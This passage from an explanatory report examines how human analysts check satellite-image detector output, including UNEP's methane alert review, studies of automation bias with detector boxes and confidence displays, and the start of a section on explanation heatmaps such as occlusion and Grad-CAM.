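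Take a candidate that the detector has labelled "aircraft". Wings and a tail would give it a distinctive shape. If it is 75 pixels long and each pixel covers 50 cm, it is 37.5 metres long, about the length of an Airbus A320 and roughly twice that of a fighter jet. A real aircraft also casts a shadow, unlike an outline painted on the concrete, and on level ground the shadow gives its height:

$$height = shadow\ length \times \tan(sun's\ elevation)$$

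If the tail's shadow is 20 metres long and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the tail is about 11.5 metres high, which also fits an A320.

Texture is the fine variation in brightness across a surface. A forest looks rough from above and a wheat field looks smooth. Pattern is the arrangement of separate things, such as the straight rows of an orchard. Car parks and cemeteries have similar patterns, and Janik and colleagues found them grouped together inside a building network. An analyst can tell them apart by size, since a car is longer than a grave, and by surroundings, since a car park usually adjoins a shop or an office.

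A second image from another date is often the most helpful check. If an object detected as an aircraft is gone the next day, it probably was one, but if it hasn't moved for five years, it may be a wreck or a decoy.

The useful cues depend on the sensor. An EMIT pixel is 60 metres across, large enough to contain an entire Airbus A320, so analysts may not be able to see the equipment that is leaking gas. They can still look for the shape of the plume. Its size and outline vary, but wind typically makes it narrow and dense at the source, then wider and fainter downwind.

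### What radar analysts look at

To measure what training changes, Matzen, Haass and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tracked the eyes of 24 people as they looked at radar images (*Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*). Radar images resemble grey photographs, but people need a lot of practice to read them correctly. Eight of the participants were professional analysts who search such images every day. Another eight, mostly radar engineers, worked with them regularly but didn't normally search them. The last eight had never seen a radar image.

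Each person saw 20 pairs of images. Each pair showed a radar image of a scene beside a map of where the radar echoes had changed between passes. Half of the pairs contained a target, a kind of change that the professionals look for at work. Participants had up to 45 seconds to rate each pair from 1 (sure there is no target) to 4 (sure there is one). No detector had marked anything on the images.

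| | Professional analysts | Regular users | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Average time per pair | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Time until first look near the target | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of fixations near the target | 38.9% | 25.3% | 17.4% |

The novices did barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. The professionals got about 15 of the 20 pairs right and the regular users 14, a gap too small to mean much with eight people in each group. The professionals' main advantage over the regular users was speed. Even the professionals misjudged about one pair in four, though they had only two images and less than a minute to decide.

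Matzen and colleagues also measured where people looked. They used a model of human vision to calculate how much each part of an image stands out (its salience), for example because it contrasts with its surroundings. On average, the area around the target held 17% of the image's salience but received 57% of the professionals' gaze, 42% of the regular users' and 27% of the novices'. The novices looked at the target more in images where it stood out, and salience accounted for 71% of the variation in their gaze from one image to the next, compared with 52% for the regular users and 2% for the professionals. These percentages are rough because only ten images had a target, but the difference is large.

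The professionals had learned to ignore radar shadows. A radar shadow is ground that the beam didn't reach, so it is black and eye-catching but gives little information about what has changed there. When the researchers removed the shadows from the salience maps, the maps' correlation with the professionals' gaze rose by a factor of 3.3, while their correlation with the novices' gaze fell by 5%. This comparison used only three people from each group. Still, it makes sense that shadows, which help analysts measure aircraft in photographs, are mostly a distraction in this task.

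The professionals also seemed to know where a change would be informative. Vegetation moves all the time, so it shows up as change on every pass, and walls never move. The informative places are those that normally stay still but can be disturbed, such as bare soil, where fresh tyre tracks can appear. The researchers mapped such places on only one image, and the professionals' gaze matched them better than the novices' did.

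In slides for the same study, Matzen, Haass and colleagues (2016) also warn that experts' habits could lead to errors if a target looks different from usual or appears in an unlikely place. The study didn't test this, but an analyst who has learned to look for methane at wellheads and compressor stations could make similar errors with a leak in open country.

### How the UN reviews a methane candidate

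The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reviews methane candidates through its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which alerts governments and companies to large leaks. MARS uses both kinds of methane detector described earlier. MARS-S2L processes new Sentinel-2 and Landsat images of more than 3,800 monitored sites every morning. The hyperspectral networks, which are for instruments with hundreds of narrow bands, search whole scenes from EMIT, Italy's PRISMA satellite and Germany's EnMAP. Analysts check their candidates in a tool called PlumeViewer.

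For a hyperspectral candidate, the analyst starts with the matched filter's gas-enhancement map, where the detector's outlines appear in light blue. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* lists the other items on the screen and explains what some of them are for. The other uses in this table are inferred from what each item contains.

| What the analyst sees | False alarm it can help expose |
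|---|---|
| Gas-enhancement map, in several versions | A streak that follows a river or ridge, or that appears in only one version |
| Layers of known infrastructure | A candidate with no likely source nearby |
| High-resolution base map | A road, dune or solar farm that resembles methane |
| The sensor's own colour image | Smoke or cloud at the time, or a structure newer than the base map |
| Wind direction and speed | A streak that runs across the wind |
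| Earlier and later passes | A mineral deposit or structure that produces the same streak every time |

Earlier and later passes matter most for weak plumes, but they are easy to misread. A streak that appears on every pass could be a mineral deposit or a leak that nobody has fixed. One gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria leaked from at least 1999 until October 2024. Analysts can use the wind to tell a leak from a deposit, because a plume changes direction with the wind and a deposit doesn't. A streak that appears only once could be a short release or the shadow of a passing cloud. When an alert is new, analysts don't yet have a later pass to check.

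MARS-S2L needs a somewhat different check because its gas map already combines two dates. Methane absorbs much more light in one of the satellites' shortwave infrared bands (SWIR2, at about 2,190 nanometres) than in another (SWIR1, at about 1,610). In simplified form, the map shows how the ratio between them has changed:

$$R = \frac{(SWIR2/SWIR1)_{today}}{(SWIR2/SWIR1)_{earlier}}$$

*R* is today's ratio of the bands divided by the ratio in the earlier image. A value below 1 suggests that methane has absorbed some of the light. If the ratio is 0.76 today and was 0.80 in the earlier image, *R* is 0.95. But *R* is also about 0.95 if today's ratio is an ordinary 0.80 and the earlier one was 0.84 because the ground was different that day. PlumeViewer also shows the two ratios separately, along with a colour image from each date, so the analyst can see which date produced the apparent plume.

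Mateo-Garcia and colleagues point out that cloud shadows, thin high cloud and smoke can also look like methane in this map. When the automatic cloud mask gets a scene wrong, analysts can relabel the scene as snow, smoke, shadow or a bad retrieval, according to UNEP IMEO's documentation. These labels also matter after a repair, because an image full of smoke shouldn't count as evidence that a leak has stopped.

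In the hyperspectral workflow, the analyst marks the real plumes as validated, either keeping the detector's outline or drawing a new one, and then deletes all other candidates with one click. This saves time, but it doesn't distinguish candidates the analyst carefully rejected from those the analyst never noticed.

At least two analysts verify each plume independently, and a third confirms it before UNEP notifies a government or company. Extra analysts catch more errors if they make different mistakes. Suppose each analyst would wrongly accept ten out of 100 false candidates. If their mistakes are unrelated, two analysts will both accept only about one. If the same ten candidates look convincing to everybody, two analysts will accept all ten, and so will a third. Analysts who look at the same map are likely to share some mistakes. The hyperspectral paper proposes comparing UNEP's labels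 with NASA's to study how often experts agree, but it doesn't report an agreement rate.

UNEP sends a notification only if the plume is recent and analysts can trace it to a facility. The notification includes a picture of the plume, the facility's name and location, its likely owner and operator, the estimated leak rate and the number of earlier detections there. According to UNEP's *Methane Leak Before and After MARS Notification*, it goes to the government, and also directly to the operator if the company belongs to UNEP's Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0. A few days later, a case manager asks what has happened. The data become public 30 days after the detection, according to UNEP's *How MARS works*.

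### What the review has produced

The hyperspectral networks entered service in April 2025, according to Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models for Multi-sensor Detection of Methane Leaks in Hyperspectral Data*. The later paper on their operation gives these figures for the first eleven months:

| | EMIT | EnMAP | PRISMA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes processed | 15,968 | 7,478 | 1,578 | 25,024 |
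| Detected plumes that analysts verified | 1,990 | 659 | 202 | 2,851 |
| Plumes notified | 642 | 120 | 72 | 834 |
| False alarms in scenes that analysts inspected | 12,469 | 14,066 | 2,203 | 28,738 |
| Candidates awaiting review | 81,900 | 18,507 | 12,371 | 112,778 |

The 2,851 figure counts plumes, although the paper describes them as distinct leaks. One leaking facility can produce several plumes on different days. Analysts had judged 31,589 candidates, verifying about 9% as plumes and rejecting the rest as false alarms. The verified share was 14% for EMIT and 4% for EnMAP. Analysts also found 1,076 plumes that the detector had missed.

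UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release, states that analysts review every AI-flagged detection before a notification goes out. That describes the notifications accurately, but for every candidate that analysts had judged, more than three had not yet been reviewed.

Fewer than a third of the verified plumes led to a notification. One reason is that a notification requires a recent plume and an identifiable facility. Another may be that more than half of the verified plumes came from coal mines, waste sites and other sources outside oil and gas, and MARS was still expanding into those sectors.

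In the 26 months from January 2024 to February 2026, MARS-S2L detections led to notifications about 2,776 plumes from 458 sources in 25 countries. Half of the plumes were in Turkmenistan. The equivalent figure for the hyperspectral networks is their 834 notifications rather than their 2,851 verified plumes, but the MARS-S2L figure covers a period more than twice as long.

Labelling an image by hand takes up to five minutes, so checking all 50,000 that MARS-S2L processes in a month could take over 4,000 hours, a month's work for about 26 people. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues report that a team of five can manage because the detector's output shows them where to look first.

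The newest figures for the whole system, from UNRIC in July 2026, cover more than 30 satellite instruments. MARS had analysed over 1.3 million satellite observations since 2023 and had contributed to more than 40 cases of mitigation since it became fully operational in 2024. AI-assisted workflows had identified 80% to 85% of the confirmed detections before expert review. That percentage covers only confirmed plumes, so it does not measure the software's accuracy, which also depends on how many of its candidates were false.

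### Evidence the detector has already used

An analyst's check is most useful when it uses information the detector didn't have. The deployed hyperspectral networks receive only the gas-enhancement map and colour, so the wind, infrastructure layers, base map and other passes are all new information. MARS-S2L, however, receives six spectral bands from both the current image and an earlier one, a map comparing the two images, a cloud mask and the wind. An analyst who checks a MARS-S2L candidate against the wind may therefore be partly repeating what the detector has already done.

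Of the 940 alerts in the first section, 156 were real. Suppose that 90% of real plumes point within 30 degrees of the estimated wind direction. A false streak that points in a random direction would do so one time in six. If the detector does not use wind direction, about 140 real alerts and 131 false ones will line up with the wind. A candidate that lines up therefore has a 52% chance of being real, up from 17% before the check.

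If the detector has learned to mark mainly streaks that follow the wind, so that 90% of its false alerts line up too, the analyst finds 140 real alerts and 706 false ones that agree with the wind. The chance that such an alert is real stays at 17%. The image looks the same in both cases. For MARS-S2L, the value of the check lies somewhere between these two cases, depending on how strongly the model relies on wind.

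If the detector used wind data but still marked a streak that runs across the wind, the analyst has good reason to doubt the detection. However, the wind data come from a weather model and could be wrong at the site.

In the test on 200 EMIT scenes, an ensemble with wind data found 216 known plumes, nine more than the ensemble without wind data that UNEP deployed. It also raised 2,118 false alarms, compared with 1,501 for the deployed ensemble. Given these results, the simpler ensemble is a reasonable choice, and because it doesn't use wind data, analysts can use the wind as an independent check on its detections.

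An analyst who uses different inputs from the network still isn't a fully independent check, because the network learned from analysts' labels and both may mistake the same mineral for methane. Another version of the filter map can reveal a calculation error, but it uses the same measurements. A second satellite gives better evidence because it measures the light again with a different instrument. At the Kamil field in Yemen, EMIT detected a plume in August 2022, and analysts then found 130 plumes from the same site in Sentinel-2 and Landsat images.

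### A pipeline next to the plume

Infrastructure is harder to weigh. A streak that starts at a compressor station is more believable than one that starts in an empty field, because a compressor is more likely to leak gas. Analysts also need to identify the infrastructure to decide whom to notify. Wind carries gas downwind, so if two facilities are close together, the one at the upwind end of the plume is the more likely source.

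Analysts risk counting a nearby facility as evidence twice. Suppose that one in ten candidates in a region is real, and that real ones are five times as likely as false ones to lie beside a facility. For a candidate beside a facility, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or from 10% to about 36%. But if the one-in-ten rate came from monitored sites that all have facilities, it already includes the effect of having one nearby, and the analyst should stay at 10%. MARS-S2L is run on a list of such sites, which UNEP compiled partly from maps of oil and gas infrastructure. The hyperspectral networks search everywhere, but their detections may also already reflect the compressor station if it was visible in their colour bands.

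Infrastructure maps can also lead an analyst to reject a candidate too quickly. A map may omit a buried pipeline or a new well, so a real leak there would seem to have no source. To reduce this risk, analysts could judge the streak with the infrastructure layers switched off, record their decision, and then switch the layers on. They could still change their minds, but others would be able to see how much the layers had influenced them.

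After analysts find the right facility, someone still has to find what is leaking. MARS-S2L detected a previously unknown source at a production site in Libya, and the operator traced the gas to tanks of used drilling mud. In Kazakhstan, an inspection found a faulty valve. The operator replaced it in April 2025, and observations from several satellites then confirmed that the emissions had stopped.

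Such inspections are the most independent evidence because they don't depend on satellite imagery, but they are rare. Oil Review Middle East's *More action on methane emissions needed*, which summarises a 2025 UNEP report, reports over 3,500 alerts in 33 countries, nearly 90% of which had received no answer. An unanswered alert may still be correct, but only imagery supports it. Analysts can't use the answered alerts to estimate an error rate for the rest, since operators may be more willing to reply when they have found and repaired something.

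### Deforestation alerts

Independent evidence is easier for analysts to get when they check deforestation alerts. MapBiomas Alerta, a Brazilian project, collects alerts from several monitoring systems, and its analysts compare high-resolution satellite images from before and after each suspected clearing. If they confirm the clearing, they redraw its boundary on the sharper image. The project then compares the area with land registers and the boundaries of protected areas.

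As in MARS, the detector flags places and people decide which reports to publish. But the deforestation analysts can confirm that the trees are gone before they look at who owns the land, so a suspicious owner needn't influence that decision. In MARS's methane review, analysts see the possible source on the screen from the start.

Analysts checking forest clearing can also wait for a better image if clouds hide the damage, because cleared forest stays cleared for years. A methane plume disperses within hours, so a satellite that passes two days later can only show whether the same source is leaking again.

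## How boxes, scores and model errors affect the analyst

Analysts have usually seen the detector's outline around a candidate before they check it against the wind or an older image. The outline can change where they look and when they stop looking. To measure that change, researchers first need to know how well people search an unmarked image.

### What people find without a detector

When 417 online workers searched Google Earth images for objects such as planes, ships and swimming pools, they found 68% of the objects that expert annotators had marked. About a third of the workers' marks were wrong. Some of these errors may have come from deliberately vague instructions, which left workers to decide, for example, whether a van was the same type of object as a saloon car. Size had the largest effect on whether workers found a target. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the chance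 was above 90% for targets covering at least 100 by 100 pixels, but under 80% for those smaller than about 66 by 66, which made up half of the targets. In a follow-up, people also missed more targets that were blurred or differed in colour from the example.

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, gave 24 geoinformatics students the better-defined task of outlining small solar panels in an aerial photograph of the Negev desert with 15 cm pixels. The students missed panels more often than they marked other things, such as a solar water heater, as panels. Their precision was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than their recall, whether they worked alone or in teams and whether the area was crowded or sparse. An outline counted as correct only if it covered more than 60% of the panel, so a badly drawn one counted as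 both a miss and a false alarm. Bad outlines therefore lowered both precision and recall, so they can't explain the gap.

Some students worked in teams of three that either voted on each panel or reviewed one another's work in turn. The teams made fewer false marks than individuals but didn't find significantly more panels. With voting, three people who each find 80% of the panels should together find about 90% if their misses are unrelated. The lack of a clear gain suggests that the students tended to miss the same panels. Six of the students had worked on annotation projects, for 22 months on average, and did no better than the rest, but six is too few to show that experience doesn't matter.

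People also scan images more slowly than detectors do. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024), which covers drone searches for missing people, estimates that an operator needs 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres of ground from a height of 30 metres. A detector could process the same view in under a tenth of a second. At the operator's rate, a square kilometre would take two hours. Participants in the experiment did worse when the missing person was further away or better hidden.

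### Correct and incorrect boxes

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments at Sandia National Laboratories on how people's decisions change when some of a detector's boxes are wrong. The participants were lay people working online. Each artificial image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and the participant had to decide whether any of them was a T with its crossbar exactly in the centre. The other letters had off-centre crossbars and looked a little like an L.

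The task resembles satellite work only in that people must inspect small, similar shapes one at a time. Its advantages are that anyone can do it and the right answer is never in doubt.

The researchers placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real detector, because a real detector tends to fail on objects that are unusual or hard to see, and people might overlook those objects with or without boxes. A false alarm was a box around an L in an image with no T. A miss was a T in an image with no boxes. Some images combined the two errors, with an unboxed T and a box around an L.

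In Experiment 1, 37 people did the task without boxes. They answered correctly on 80% of the images and found 74% of the Ts. In Experiment 2, 208 people saw boxes that were correct on between 50% and 95% of the images, depending on their group. The last column of the table shows the score, calculated from the design, that someone would get by answering "present" whenever there is a box and never looking at the letters.

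| Images with correct boxes | Participants' correct answers | Correct answers from following every box |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

Someone who follows every box scores higher than the boxes' accuracy, because a box around the wrong letter still leads to the right answer if there is a T elsewhere. In satellite work, the same mistake would mean reporting the wrong building.

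Participants scored higher when the boxes were more accurate, but their own judgment added less to the score. When the boxes were right half of the time, participants scored 20 points more than they would have by following the boxes without checking, but when the boxes were right 95% of the time, they scored no more than they would have that way.

Matzen and colleagues conclude that even poor boxes help, since every group in Experiment 2 beat the 80% of Experiment 1. Some of that gain may come from better workers, though. The people in Experiment 2 had a "master" qualification for consistently good work, which Experiment 1 didn't require, and only master workers saw the boxes that were 50% or 60% correct.

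### False alarms are easier to catch than misses

The overall scores don't show the large difference between the two kinds of error. The next table shows how often people rejected a false box and how often they found a T that had no box. Each cell gives the results for boxes that were 70%, 80% and 90% correct.

| Participants | False boxes rejected | Unmarked Ts found |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: master workers | 94%, 97%, 89% | 66%, 67%, 52% |
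| Experiment 3: only one kind of error per group | 78%, 74%, 64% | 48%, 43%, 37% |
| Experiment 4: told only to do their best | 41%, 33%, 55% | 28%, 20%, 30% |
| Experiment 4: told that images without a T matter most | 69%, 44%, 58% | 51%, 36%, 38% |
| Experiment 5: warned about all model errors | 49%, 64%, 63% | 35%, 35%, 41% |
| Experiment 5: warned about missed Ts | 41%, 45%, 44% | 30%, 31%, 32% |

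People without boxes found 74% of the Ts. Every group in the table found a smaller share of the unmarked Ts, so the boxes made people worse at finding the targets that the supposed model had missed.

Experiment 3, with 587 people, tested whether the mix of false alarms and misses matters. In one comparison, the boxes were 90% correct and there were 12 errors. With eight false alarms and four misses, people rejected 89% of the false boxes and found 44% of the unmarked Ts. With four false alarms and eight misses, they rejected 50% and found 26%. The difference for false boxes is too large to be chance, though the difference for unmarked Ts could be. Regular false alarms seem to remind people to check the boxes.

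Experiments 4 and 5, with about 300 people each, tested whether instructions help. Telling people that images without a T mattered most made them search the images without boxes for longer, and they found more of the unmarked Ts. A general warning about model errors also seemed to help, but a specific warning that the model might miss Ts made no clear difference. For satellite work, this suggests asking operators to confirm that an unmarked area is empty instead of only telling them that the detector misses things, although these checks reduce the time the detector saves.

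The largest difference in the table is between master workers, who rejected about nine in ten false boxes, and ordinary workers, who rejected fewer than half. This compares Experiment 2 with the "do their best" group in Experiment 4, which had the same images, the same boxes and almost the same instructions.

One reason may be how the researchers removed careless participants. They excluded anyone who got fewer than 60% of the images right, which in Experiment 1 removed most of the people who were clicking at random. But when at least 70% of the boxes are correct, a careless person can follow every box, score 80% or more and stay in the data. Some of the people who overlooked unmarked Ts were therefore probably not searching. The percentages shouldn't be applied to analysts whose job is to search, but false boxes were easier to catch than unmarked Ts in every group.

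Among people whose boxes were right half of the time, those who overestimated the boxes' accuracy handled 67% of the errors correctly, while those who estimated it correctly handled 85% correctly. Overlooking errors may have caused the overestimates, since people who overlook errors will think there are fewer of them. The difference therefore doesn't show that telling operators the true error rate would make them more careful.

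### Why missed objects are harder to catch

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, attribute the difference to the work each error requires. A person can reject a false box just by looking inside it, but has to search the whole image to find a missed object. That search takes effort and may still fail, and an image that looks empty gives them no reason to start it.

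Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough, or to overlook things that the automation didn't flag. People in the letter experiments did both, and their response times suggest that the two errors have different causes. In Experiment 3, people who wrongly accepted a false box answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't checked. People who overlooked an unmarked T took about as long as those who found it, so many of them seem to have searched, but not well enough.

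A box can also draw attention away from the rest of the image. The best evidence comes from radiology, and *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews it. In 1993, Krupinski and colleagues showed trainee radiologists chest X-rays with a circle around one region. The trainees became better at judging tumours inside the circle and worse at detecting tumours outside it. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as no mark. Drew and colleagues tracked eye movements in a laboratory letter search in 2012 and confirmed that marks narrowed the area people searched.

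In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein used eye tracking to divide missed targets into search errors, where the person never looked at the target, and recognition errors, where the person looked at it but misjudged it. Their 120 observers searched computer-generated outdoor scenes for armed people among unarmed ones. A real detector drew red boxes around people it classed as armed and blue boxes around the others. The boxes reduced false alarms but did not significantly change search errors.

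That result doesn't contradict the radiology studies, because the display was different. The boxes marked both armed and unarmed people, so they gave observers a reason to look at most of the places where a target could be. A satellite display with boxes only around suspected ships doesn't direct analysts to the ships it leaves unmarked.

Deza and colleagues also compared observers who had found more targets than the detector with those who had found fewer. The weaker group didn't outperform the detector even with its help. That is partly because the groups were defined by how they compared with the detector, but the result still suggests that adding a person to a detector doesn't automatically improve performance.

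Boxes can reduce attention to missed objects and still increase the total number found. Let *r* be the detector's recall, *a* the share of correctly boxed objects that people accept, and *m* the share of unboxed objects that they find. The share of all objects found is then

$$found = r\,a + (1-r)\,m$$

In the letter task, people accepted about 99% of correct boxes, and master workers with boxes that were 90% correct found 52% of the unmarked Ts. At these rates, people using a detector with a recall of 84%, like the ship detector in the first section, would find about 91% of the objects (0.84 × 0.99 + 0.16 × 0.52), compared with 74% without boxes. But they would find 52% of the objects the detector missed, instead of 74%.

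With these numbers, boxes reduce the total number of objects found only if the detector's recall is below about 47%. If people find only 30% of the unboxed objects, the break-even point rises to about 64%. The exact figures apply to letters rather than ships, but the calculation shows that a mediocre detector is worth having only if people keep searching for unboxed objects.

It also treats missed objects as interchangeable, as they were in the letter experiments. Real detectors miss some kinds of object, such as boats unlike those in the training images, more often than others. An operator could find more boats in total and still overlook most boats of one type. Kneusel and Mozer make the related point that highlighting is unlikely to help if people and the network fail on the same targets.

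Professional analysts look outside the detector's boxes. For every three detected plumes that the UN's methane analysts verified, they found more than one that the detector had missed. This ratio does not measure how many plumes the analysts overlooked.

### How many false boxes are too many

Gastelum and colleagues recommend lowering the detector's threshold, which produces more false boxes but fewer misses, because false alarms are easier to catch than misses. They add that an analyst's coworkers often review positive findings and may catch a false alarm the analyst accepted, but nobody reviews an object that nobody has marked.

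Older radar studies show the limits of this advice. In 1986, Jauer and colleagues tested people who had to find targets in radar images, with and without software that marked candidates. See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, give their results:

| Help from the software | Probability of finding the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Marks with three false alarms per image | 0.67 |
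| Marks with one false alarm per image | 0.90 |
| Marks with no false alarms | 0.93 |

One false alarm per image did little harm, and three cancelled the whole benefit.

See and colleagues then ran their own test for the US Air Force with real radar images taken from an aircraft. Twelve observers looked for a Scud missile launcher parked near a truck of similar shape and a communications van. They saw 180 images with four boxes on each and the same 180 without boxes. The boxes made them more confident but not faster or more accurate.

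That isn't surprising given the 1986 results. Each image had one launcher and four boxes, so normally at least three boxes were around something else. Observers did best when most of the boxes were around vehicles, even though only one vehicle was the launcher. When all four boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than with no boxes.

These observers felt surer of their answers with the boxes, but their answers were no better. Evaluating a display by asking its users can therefore be misleading.

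The argument for a lower threshold is strong when analysts can reject a false box at a glance. It is weaker for the UN's methane analysts, who already reject most candidates, may need several checks for each one and have a long backlog.

Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to correct alerts. Matzen and colleagues cite experiments in which people tracked a moving object while monitoring an automated system. When false alarms were frequent, people were slower and made more errors, even when an alert was correct. If a display is nearly always wrong, operators may therefore dismiss real objects too readily, which is the opposite of automation bias.

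### Displayed confidence

A box looks the same whether the detector's score was 0.51 or 0.99, so displaying the score should help people decide which boxes to check. Jones, Trumbo and colleagues compared five versions of a visual search task in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*. One version showed no confidence scores. The other four showed scores that were appropriate, random, overconfident or underconfident.

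Random scores probably hurt performance. Non-random scores probably kept people accurate over time better than no scores did, but appropriate scores didn't seem to help more than overconfident or underconfident ones.

The overconfident version most resembles the methane detector in the first section, whose scores were too high to be read as probabilities. Overconfidence did no visible harm, possibly because biased scores, unlike random ones, can still put candidates in the right order. But they would mislead an operator who used them to decide how many candidates could go unchecked, so the result is not a reason to skip calibration.

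People's trust also depends on which scores they have seen before. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, asked 605 lay people to correct a simulated classifier's labels on 25 photographs of dogs. Different groups saw the classifier's confidence as a number, a bar or a more complex chart, or didn't see it. The participants then judged labels on another 25 photographs without any confidence display.

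People who had first seen only low-confidence cases changed 22% of the later labels, compared with 11% for those who had seen only high-confidence cases. The classifier performed equally well for both groups in the second round. Groups that had seen a mixture changed 17% or 18%, whether the cases came in random order, from low to high confidence, or from high to low.

These percentages show how often people disagreed with the classifier, but not how often they were right to disagree. Still, an operator who reviews only the top of a sorted list may come to trust the detector too much, and one who sees only doubtful cases may start to reject correct detections. Mixing some ordinary cases into either workload would give operators a more accurate impression of the detector.

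### Graded highlighting instead of boxes

Kneusel and Mozer tested a display that makes each part of an image stand out according to the classifier's confidence. They call this soft highlighting, as opposed to hard highlighting, which draws a box around everything above a confidence threshold.

Kneusel and Mozer's first tests used a grid of 100 handwritten digits, in which lay people had 15 seconds to find all ten 2s. Digits with higher confidence scores appeared darker. The scores came from simulated classifiers, and even a poor one seemed to help. With a classifier that was wrong 36% of the time, people needed 10.7 seconds to find eight targets, compared with 11.4 seconds without highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer admit that they tried several measures before settling on this one, so the result is weak evidence that such a poor classifier helps. The benefit of better classifiers was much clearer.

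In another test, 41 people saw either graded shading or two shades, dark for scores above 0.5 and light for the rest. Graded shading had a small to medium advantage in the number of targets found. The two-shade version, like a detector's threshold, hides how close each score was to the cut-off.

In these tests, people knew how many targets there were, so they never had to decide when to stop searching. Another test, with 31 people, used grids with zero, one or two targets. With two targets, people found more of them when the classifier was better, and random shading appeared to be worse than no shading. When there was no target, highlighting didn't change how long people searched before giving up, which suggests that soft highlighting didn't make them stop early.

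Kneusel and Mozer then had lay people search for McDonald's restaurants in greyscale satellite images of American towns. A real neural network scored every part of each image. Hard highlighting drew a red box around each likely location. Each image had two to 15 boxes, with an average of six, although no image contained more than one restaurant. Soft highlighting tinted the image red, more strongly where the score was higher. They report that soft highlighting outperformed boxes on these images too.

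In the first satellite experiment, 84 people had to keep clicking until they found the restaurant, and they knew every image had one. This tests how quickly a display leads people to a target, but it can't show whether they would have given up on a restaurant the network had left grey.

A red tint works on a greyscale photograph because the photograph has no colour of its own, but it would hide information in a colour image or a gas-enhancement map. It is also easy to mistake for an explanation heatmap, as are other maps of a network's scores.

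The timing of a display can matter as much as its design. Kneusel and Mozer cite a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists saw marks either together with the image or after their own first reading. Marks shown with the image worsened the radiologists' performance, mostly because they detected fewer of the unmarked targets, while marks shown later had little effect. Delaying the boxes would protect an analyst's own search but give up most of the time saved, because the analyst would have to search every image first.

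### Does expertise protect analysts?

Most of these experiments tested lay people, and many used artificial images. To see whether expertise matters, Gastelum and colleagues ran a test based on nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Participants searched ground-level photographs for the curved cooling towers typical of power stations. The photographs also showed smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. Simulated boxes were correct 80% of the time. A few nuclear fuel experts from Sandia did the same task as a larger group of online workers.

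Both the online workers and the experts did better when the boxes were correct. When the boxes were wrong, the online workers did worse than they had without boxes, but the experts did no worse. Novices who weren't sure what a cooling tower looks like may have deferred to the box, whereas the experts could see that it was wrong.

The test included so few experts that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Poor marks have misled other professionals. Kneusel and Mozer cite a 2001 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which certified radiologists did better with marks from an accurate classifier and worse with marks from a poor one. With the poor classifier, they mainly overlooked tumours that it hadn't marked.

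The targets may explain the difference. An expert recognises a cooling tower at a glance, while a tumour can be ambiguous even to a radiologist. If so, an analyst should easily reject an "aircraft" box around a fuel truck but find a faint methane streak harder to judge. Gastelum and colleagues also expect inspectors to behave more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment.

The professional radar analysts in the previous section were tested without boxes. Repeating that test with boxes, some of them wrong, would directly measure how boxes affect trained analysts.

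## How explanation heatmaps are computed and tested

A box shows where a detector found something, but not which parts of the image led to the detection. Explanation heatmaps estimate how much each part influenced the result, often using colours that run from blue for little influence to red for a lot. Software computes these estimates either by altering the image and measuring how the output changes, or by tracing the output backwards through the network.

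### Occlusion

The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image with a plain colour, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. It then moves the patch and repeats. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, define a pixel's importance as the average fall over all the patches that cover it:

$$\Phi(j,k)=\frac{1}{n_{jk}}\sum_{\Omega\,\ni\,(j,k)}\left[f(x)-f(x_{\Omega})\right]$$

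Here *f(x)* is the score for the original image, *f(x<sub>Ω</sub>)* is the score with patch *Ω* covered, and *n<sub>jk</sub>* is the number of patches that cover the pixel. For example, a ship might score 0.90 in the original image, 0.20 when a patch hides most of the hull, and 0.60 when another patch hides the stern and the wake. A pixel under both patches gets the average of the two drops in score, 0.70 and 0.30, which is 0.50.

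Occlusion is easy to understand and needs no access to the network's internals, but it is slow. Klotz and colleagues used a patch 50 pixels wide and moved it 10 pixels at a time. On a 512-pixel tile, that would take more than 2,000 runs of the network. Patch size also limits the map's detail. A 50-pixel patch is 25 metres wide at half-metre resolution but half a kilometre wide in a Sentinel-2 image. A smaller patch gives a finer map, but it may hide too little of the object to change the score.

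### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, needs only one run forwards through the network and part of one backwards. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe these steps:

1. Run the network and choose the score to explain, *y*, such as the score for "ship".
2. Take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each feature map *A<sup>k</sup>* is a small grid of activations, which tend to be high where a particular visual pattern occurs.
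3. For every value in every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast *y* would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and replace negative totals with zero.
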